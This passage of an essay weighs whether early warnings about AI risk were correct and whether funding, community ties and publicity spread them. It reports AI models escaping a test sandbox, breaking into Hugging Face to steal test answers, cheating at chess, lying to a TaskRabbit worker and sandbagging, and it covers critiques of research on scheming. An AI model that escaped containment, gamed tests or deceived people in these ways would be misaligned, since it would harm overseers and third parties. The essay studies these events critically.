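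His second rule is easier to defend. Matthews still thinks this kind of speculation is hazardous, and cites the Extropians, whose mailing list gave Yudkowsky some of his first readers, as a case where it went badly wrong. A reader who ignores all futurism avoids a lot of nonsense but misses an occasional true warning, and in 2015 Matthews had no obvious way to tell that the warning about AI was one.

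Matthews concedes less than his title suggests. He says the people he met were right to take seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society, but he doesn't say they were right about the size of the danger, on which they disagreed then and still do. Olah's career is good evidence that AI became important, but not that it will cause a catastrophe. The objection about 10<sup>52</sup> people was sound in 2015 and still is. If the chance of disaster is several per cent, nobody needs to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number to justify working on it.

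He discloses that he now works for the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety and of MIRI in particular. That gives him a reason to think well of the field, but his account of his reasoning in 2015 matches what he published at the time.

Together with the history of the field, his account makes a respectable case that a minority was correcting the majority's error. In 2015 the concern was a minority view, even among experts. Many of those experts had no good grounds for dismissing it because, as Krueger found, they had not thought about it. The minority had reasons for its concern, including Wiener's argument about badly specified aims and Bostrom's about resistance to interference.

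In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that fits Wiener's argument. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, but the models had pursued a good score at the expense of what the testers wanted, as Wiener had feared a machine would. The weakest part of the case is the fourth condition, that the minority's reasons moved the majority, because the most prominent converts spoke out only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared.

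### The objection from films

A sceptic can grant that the warning was sound and still doubt that the minority did much to spread it. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, so the public was familiar with the idea of machines turning on people long before Bostrom became well known. On this view, presidents and popes would have said much the same about AI once language models became impressive, even if LessWrong had never existed.

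The films were just as well known in 2015, when most people still dismissed the concern, so they cannot explain why opinion later changed. If anything, they had made the idea easier to laugh at. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, remembers constant comparisons with *The Terminator* and people rolling their eyes. The films also mostly leave out the dissenters' argument. In *The Terminator* a military computer decides to exterminate humanity, whereas the dissenters claimed that a machine with an ordinary task and no hostility could be just as dangerous. *2001* comes closer, since its computer kills the crew when they plan to disconnect it. But Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on that film, so it hardly counts as an independent source.

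The part of the objection about language models is harder to answer, because nobody can know how the 2020s would have gone without the dissenters. Still, films could not have provided people who had spent years working on the problem. When governments decided in 2023 to test advanced models, they could draw on research agendas going back almost a decade.

### The worried people who built it

henryaj has been an effective altruist since about 2013 and agrees that Matthews got it wrong. But henryaj thinks that being right may have made things worse, because many of the people who worried about AI early took important jobs at the companies building it. The philosopher Émile Torres, who is hostile to the movement, had made a harsher version of this argument in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Torres holds that those who warned about artificial general intelligence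 (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across the board, have done more to hasten it than its enthusiasts have.

The connections between the people warning about AI and the people building it start with DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped to found. Afterwards Hassabis asked Peter Thiel for money to start the company, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's posts had convinced of the danger, invested the following year. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and in 2011 he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

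Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, were worried too. Altman wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI, and said Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was partly teasing a critic, as Torres admits, so his remarks are weak evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. The founders' own fear of the technology is much better established, since they wrote about it before their companies were famous.

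In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and invested $25 million.

People worried about AI catastrophe also contributed two of the methods behind today's chatbots. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and Amodei helped invent as a way to make AI do what people want. People pick the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Without some training of this kind, a language model only continues whatever text it sees. The training makes it answer questions and follow instructions, which made it a product.

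The other method was scaling. A group that included several effective altruists found that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as its builders add computing power and data. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by roughly the same fraction, so a company can use cheap training runs to predict roughly how well an expensive one will do. That made spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run much less risky. henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to train the next model on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

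The warning contained two claims, that AI would be extraordinarily powerful and that it would be dangerous. The first was a good reason to invest in AI. The few people who accepted both claims early could conclude that they should build it themselves before someone more careless did.

henryaj compares them with Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard patented the idea, kept it from the wider scientific community and urged colleagues not to publish theirs. Only when he believed that Germany was working on a bomb did he press the American government to build one. In henryaj's view the people worried about AI should have started with Szilard's first plan but went straight to his second, at a time when it was not obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions of dollars on training language models. Having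 raced to stay ahead of China, American companies may simply have started a race, and in 2026 a Chinese laboratory released an open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best at a fraction of the price.

The comparison raises problems for both sides. Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements despite his appeals. A pact of silence about AI would have needed the same cooperation from people who did not share the fear. But Szilard's second plan also rested on a mistake, since the German project turned out to be far from building a bomb. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the weapon on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached Truman.

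### Would others have done it anyway?

henryaj concedes that all this might have happened without the worried people. The fullest argument on the point concerns human feedback. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work he had done on the method between 2017 and 2020.

A commenter replied that training with human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020. The commenter said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. The commenter added that no other laboratory working on capabilities, apart from Anthropic, had set up human feedback in the meantime.

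Christiano thought that John Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and whose team built ChatGPT, would have arrived at this method or something equally good anyway. He also argued that training a model to imitate good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. Others in the discussion pointed out that ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

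The two sides disagreed less about the amount of money than about its effect. The commenter guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would raise it by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the extra money would bring AGI forward by a week or two. Taking all effects into account, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The commenter thought that money aimed directly at AGI might matter three to five times as much as other AI spending, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

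The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 provides some evidence. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example dialogues instead of human feedback, and it became notorious for insulting and threatening users. The commenter took this as a sign that training on example dialogues was not good enough for a product companies could sell. If the guess was correct, Christiano probably underestimated how much his method mattered to the first commercial success. But companies would then have had a strong reason to look for something better, and human feedback was not an obscure idea by 2023, since OpenAI had published it.

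An estimate of a few weeks for one product also leaves out the companies themselves, where the case against the worried people is stronger. Hassabis was looking for money when hardly any respectable investor would discuss AGI, and at OpenAI Amodei pushed for scaling despite his colleagues' doubts. But Hinton's group won the image-recognition contest in 2012 without help from anyone on LessWrong, and technology companies soon began hiring people who knew deep learning. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind all the leading language models, for ordinary language processing. Given all this, somebody would probably have trained very large language models eventually. Fear of AI plausibly brought the race forward by some years, but Torres's suggestion that there would probably be no race today without the "doomers" goes too far.

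Torres also concludes that governments should stop listening to these people. That conclusion is relevant to whether they are fit to manage the danger, but not to whether the danger exists.

It is also not certain that a faster start did harm. Christiano argued that if safety researchers avoid a useful technique while models keep growing, someone will later apply it to a much more powerful model, and capabilities will jump suddenly. Another commenter replied that it would be even better if everyone agreed not to rush.

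The defence that others would have developed human feedback anyway also weakens the credit that people worried about AI catastrophe can claim. If companies would have developed it because customers want helpful chatbots, they would have done much other safety work for the same reason. One critic told Christiano that, if so, his research had made no difference either way. He replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, as in most of science. That is true, but it applies equally to any harm the research caused.

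In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic as an attempt to start a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose the company for a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the firms they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His evidence that the good outweighs the harm is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

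Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time and started the AI boom. This suggests that one cautious company could not have stopped the boom, though OpenAI had also been founded by people who feared AI.

### Laws, letters and pauses

Founding a company is a change of conduct, so conduct had changed a great deal by 2021. But the fifth condition means little unless the warning leads governments and companies to build AI more slowly or more safely than they otherwise would.

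Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including through a model that evades its developer's control. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that companies with annual revenue over $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by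 the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These laws show that the concern has had effects well beyond speeches, and companies must now disclose serious incidents. But the laws mainly require disclosure and checks, and do not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one.

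Employees of AI companies launched a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face break-in became public. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at the launch, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers believed that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

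Signers of the letter included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same evening, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a count of 546 signers from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent). His *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* adds that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages don't show that the rest disagreed.

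Mowshowitz admired the careful vagueness that let so many people sign, but Soares disliked it. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying the bridge could make commuting dramatically better.

The letter is still only a statement, and signing it carried little risk for people whose employers endorsed it. It is useful mainly as evidence about neglect. The signers accept the risk but say that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios referred to. Two companies may both prefer both slowing down to neither doing so, but each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Better arguments about the danger will not change this, because the companies already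 believe in the danger. They need a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating.

A few companies have slowed down anyway. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses were reactions to failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

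Amodei had meanwhile changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of that period's models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks differently because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. The dissenters had long warned of both developments, but by his own account recent events moved him to act.

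On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

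Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four.

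| Measure | Estimated median effect on timing |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

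Christiano, who was arguing that ChatGPT did little to speed up AI, estimated that it did so by one to four weeks. Even on his estimate, ChatGPT sped up AI by more than Anthropic's delay is likely to slow it. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods and refer to different milestones, but only a large error would reverse the result.

Readers on LessWrong wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished one round of training and be using its computers for the next stage. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would be tempted to expose it. Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh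 (2026), in *AI*. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The strongest restrictions on AI in 2026 came from people with other worries. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of the year, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. In one poll, 77 per cent of Americans were worried about higher electricity rates. Slowing construction may well slow AI, but neighbours who object to a data centre because of their electricity bills are not acting on Bostrom's reasons,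 so their opposition does not help to meet the fourth condition.

The dissenters disagree about whether conduct has changed enough. The signers of the 2015 open letter wanted research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and universities, government institutes and the companies themselves now do it. Those who wanted the companies to stop have got very little. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland's group wants one as soon as possible, as a first step towards a deal with China. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and offering to slow to 50. After the 14-day promise, he corrected the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström,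 2026).

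## The view that money and organisation spread the concern

People who argue about how far Anthropic should slow down mostly agree that AI might cause a catastrophe. Other critics say so many people came to believe this because a small movement with rich donors paid for forums, fellowships, research posts and open letters until a minority's view looked like the general view of experts. They think the events of 2023 show how much influence the movement had, not that AI is dangerous.

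*Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, describes how philanthropy can skew published opinion even when nobody acts in bad faith. Some scholars may flatter a funder on purpose, but a funder who sincerely rewards work they find convincing will skew opinion too. Research posts with no teaching also attract people who would otherwise have studied something else.

### Ahmed's study of the community

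*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, gives the most detailed version of this view. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022, after the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up a philanthropy that funded the field. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had kept meeting a close-knit group of people at AI events who shared these ideas. They were outside the mainstream but well placed to have influence, and Ahmed wanted to see what a great deal of new money would do for them.

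The study is about how the community forms and keeps itself going. It describes the community's epistemic culture, the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge, at four sites. It does not test whether AI is dangerous. It also leaves out the rival community of AI ethics researchers, so it has no comparison group. Its main claim, according to a summary that Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) published for a talk by Ahmed, is that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people who study threats to human survival have merged into one community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other.

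The paper treats forums and career advice as one site. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the field's ethics. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends free evenings on safety papers posted to those forums. By then, one community has guided most of the student's major decisions.

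Forecasts and funding can also reinforce each other, as the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), illustrates. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its president, Emily Oehlsen, explained in 2026 that the foundation was giving more, and faster, partly because many experts now expected powerful AI sooner. The same announcement included $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is progressing. But Oehlsen also cited evidence from outside this loop, the revenue of AI companies, which no foundation controls.

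On this view, research papers are the third place where money and organisation spread the concern. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a forum for alignment research that admits authors, even professional alignment researchers, only once existing members have come to trust them.

Funders also ran prize competitions. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead explained that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was offering prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI. After the fund's parent company went bankrupt, Beckstead added that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy then held a similar contest and received 135 entries. It also gave $75,000 to the organisers of a forecasting tournament that it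 had not funded. Offering a prize for changing the donor's mind is an odd way to spread propaganda, but it shows openness only if the entries can change which grants the donor makes.

The Future Fund matters to Ahmed's argument because it let the community's money reach people outside the community. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, which is not a strong source, the fund made 262 grants worth $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used the fund's money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and that they saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed had asked the co-authors what the study would be worth if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The fund collapsed in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

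None of this bears directly on whether AI is dangerous, because the origin of a belief does not settle its truth. Anyone can check Wiener's argument about badly specified aims without knowing who funded discussion of it. Origins matter more to people who cannot check the argument and have to rely on how many experts accept it, as ministers mostly did in 2023. If a hundred researchers owe their posts to one donor who chose them partly for their views, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a hundred people who reached the same view separately.

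### Where the money came from

The field had little money for a long time. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff write that a small group of private donors funded it modestly at first, until Musk's gift in 2015 and a new programme at Open Philanthropy in 2016 increased the scale of funding. The table compares their figures, and those of Longterm Wiki and Coefficient Giving, with the early offers to the institute that became MIRI.

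| When | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Peter Thiel | Matching offer of up to $100,000 |
| 2010 | Jaan Tallinn and others | Matching offer of up to $125,000 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | $10 million |
| 2016–2023 | Open Philanthropy | $330 million in all |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32 million in four months |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million |
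| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected |

Transformer reported more than $205 million in funding from Coefficient Giving between January 2024 and late 2025. The foundation's own total for those two years is $519 million. The figures probably differ because the foundation reports what it has committed, and some of its grants run for two or three years.

Much of this money goes on building the field. Oehlsen wrote that the foundation considers it part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Critics could find a strong example of money being used to recruit prestigious people in the initial $10 million given to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The grant is for an institute that will encourage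 top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the foundation approved it 12 days after first talking to him.

The money also reaches people who inform the public. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay by Carla Zoe Cremer, lists university institutes, think tanks and journalism projects that the movement's donors supported, including Vox's Future Perfect section. Cremer argued that grants carried ideas across barriers that normally restrain favours and bias. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared the movement's work on AI safety with its work on tropical diseases and on growing meat from cells. In all three they saw an ambition to direct research and to change who counts as an expert.

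Defenders reply that every scientific field needs money. The US Navy's research office supported the magnetic surveys that confirmed continental drift, and people don't doubt the findings because of it. But the Navy had no stake in whether continents moved, whereas Coefficient Giving cares a great deal about AI risk and chooses whom to support accordingly. A closer comparison is a charity that funds research into one disease. Such charities support good science, but they also have a reason to keep public attention on their disease.

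A better defence is that large grants came too late to have caused the early developments. By the time Musk gave $10 million, a hundred times Thiel's first offer, the idea was already in the standard AI textbook, Bostrom's book had come out, and Hawking and Russell had warned the public. Large grants explain much better what happened next, when the movement could afford to pay students, fund conferences and place staff near governments. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

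Donors have trouble finding out whether their grants to reduce AI risk work. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental funders can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, whereas extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to learn from it. Grantmakers therefore rely on indirect signs, and which signs they trust depends on what they already believe. The usual example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. People in the field still disagree over whether it bought some influence over safety or just helped the company develop AI faster.

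### A small world

Critics also say that the people who receive this money know one another too well. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and go out with one another, and who have friends and partners at the companies they are supposed to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The article's sources thought people generally handle such conflicts in good faith.

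Speed is part of the cause. Someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years does not want to wait three months for a conference to review a paper. Krueger, who has worked on both sides of the divide, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

The charge of insularity has persisted even though the field is no longer obscure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) still calls the safety community "insular", with its own terms and sources and with overlapping funders. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. It found that researchers mostly stayed within their own field and that the links between the two fields were fragile, which makes the ethics researchers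 insular as well. The editors of the special issue that carried Ahmed's study told Hendrix that they had asked around for papers about power that had struggled to get published, and that the contributors had then helped review one another's work.

Friendship among researchers would matter little if outsiders regularly checked the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie alone scored the papers. The result shows a weakness in alignment research, but the study had no matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers, so it does not show that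 the rest of the field does better.

The most damaging criticism of this kind came from inside government. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes to talk. Scheming means that an AI system secretly and strategically pursues aims its makers did not intend. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up because it took such dangers seriously.

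In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the American space programme, and taught her sign language. She learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Francine Patterson credited the gorilla Koko with more than a thousand signs. Then Herb Terrace, a Columbia psychologist who had at first believed such claims, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers and tallied Nim's behaviour. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's most famous long sentence was a string of 16 signs demanding an orange. After Terrace published, funders abandoned ape language research.

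Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming repeats four of the old mistakes. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its findings in overstated language. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told the worker it was blind to get past a test designed to keep out machines. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse the web itself. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so it may simply have been following instructions.

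Some findings stood up better to criticism. When researchers set OpenAI's o3 model to play chess against a far stronger program, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the researchers also counted some surprising moves as attempts to cheat, though these may just have been bad moves.

They put part of the blame on the community. Most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, which they say creates a constant risk of groupthink. They still think the danger deserves serious study, which is why they ask for better experiments. Terrace's recordings showed that the evidence for talking apes was bad. Finding that an experiment on scheming is bad likewise discredits that evidence without settling whether models scheme.

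One of their complaints does not apply to the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, since nobody had written a story to tempt the models into it. But it is a single incident, and stealing test answers is clearer evidence of a model pursuing a high score than of a hidden long-term plan. Oehlsen mentions that the chief scientist of Redwood Research helped carry out an independent investigation of the break-in, and the same passage announces more than $70 million for Redwood. He was independent of OpenAI, which mattered most, but not of the movement that had predicted such events. This does little harm here, because OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.

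### The year of panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who edits the newsletter *AI Panic*, applied the argument about money to the press. *2023*, published by Techdirt, calls that year "the year of AI panic" and dates the turn to February, when a *New York Times* columnist published a conversation in which Microsoft's new chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer remarked that one normally fixes a software fault and apologises, but that this fault had become one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. Editors then competed for the most alarming headline, and by June *Time* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

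Weiss-Blatt thinks earlier donations made it easier for the concern to spread. Effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on extinction from AI since 2014. By Weiss-Blatt's count, the two groups behind the 2023 open letters each depended on one donor. Musk had supplied nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's funds, and Open Philanthropy over 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's. Weiss-Blatt does not say which years these shares cover, and also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calculated that half a billion dollars spent on malaria would have saved 100,000 lives.

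This is a convincing account of the coverage, and it fits Kuran and Sunstein's idea of availability cascades, which can spread true warnings as well as false ones. Weiss-Blatt quotes several frightening predictions but does not answer the reasoning behind any of them. Pinker's calculation also holds only if the danger is negligible, which is the point in dispute.

The donors had spent half a billion dollars since 2014, which is a lot for a philanthropic cause but only 0.1 to 0.25 per cent of the $200 billion to $500 billion that Christiano's critic guessed was invested in AI in 2023 alone. If money alone decided what people believed about AI, they would have believed the optimists at the AI companies.

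### Whom the fear serves

The fear of extinction may also serve the AI companies. On 30 May 2023, the day the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, the philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They accepted that AI might one day go rogue and wipe out humanity, but denied that this should be a global priority. They argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from people who use a technology to gather power and wealth, and that a malicious or reckless person with AI's help could do the same harm as a rogue AI much earlier. In their view, the heads of the AI companies were best placed to gather such power, and the rules they were asking for would entrench them. Lazar and colleagues distrusted anyone who wanted to "profit from bringing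 the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

They also argued that the signers faced a dilemma. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was further off and depended on some unforeseen scientific advance, it was more urgent to address the harm AI was already doing, the inequality it was sure to worsen, and the ways governments and companies could use it to undermine freedoms.

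AI executives could sincerely fear the technology and still keep developing it because their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but that hardly makes their behaviour reassuring. The claim about urgency was based on the state of AI in 2023 and is weaker now that companies are interrupting their own training over safety. The point about power has held up better. A government that comes to fear only rogue machines may hand control of AI to a few firms, which people who worry about misaligned AI have no reason to welcome either.

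*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how companies and newspapers can benefit from talk of extinction. It makes a company's product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can also bring in costly rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot, and it draws attention away from copyright, privacy and low pay. Newspapers gain readers, and well-meaning academics may end up promoting the companies unintentionally. Kamala Harris made a related complaint at the time of the Bletchley summit, recounted in *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024). She asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

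A motive to repeat a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. The companies also cannot have invented this concern, since Wang calls it as old as the field of AI and quotes a warning Wiener gave in 1960, half a century before DeepMind was founded. Critics of the movement disagree about the role of profit. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that profit explains half or less of why the leading AI companies exist, because their founders believed before they started the companies that superhuman AI would bring either utopia or extinction.

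A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinised research papers before publication, and that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. A company that profited from fear would have done the opposite. But this is one anonymous person's recollection, and a company could still like its chief executive's grand warnings while disliking a specific finding about its own product. Transformer calls this combination safety-washing. Unlike tobacco firms, which denied that smoking was dangerous, AI firms announce the danger and present themselves as the people to handle it.

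Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the field's origins through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics. *Whose Safety?* builds on their argument and adds that AI companies design their published safety frameworks internally, without any democratic process. The complaint about democracy holds whatever one thinks of transhumanists. Bristow and colleagues observe that a field with objectionable origins may still develop in a valuable direction, and that even Gebru and Torres are unsure how many AI developers share the ideas they criticise.

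### Telling promotion from persuasion

Money, publicity and arguments spread together after 2015, so the growth of concern cannot by itself show which of them caused it. The two accounts make different predictions only where one of these changes without the others.

An experiment could distinguish persuasion by reasons from promotion. Researchers would give one group of officials or engineers the best argument that AI might escape control, and a second group the same argument with an essential step missing. Half of each group would also see a list of famous signatories. If reasons persuade people, the complete argument should persuade readers more than the incomplete one, with or without the names. The names would be working as promotion if they persuaded readers equally with either argument.

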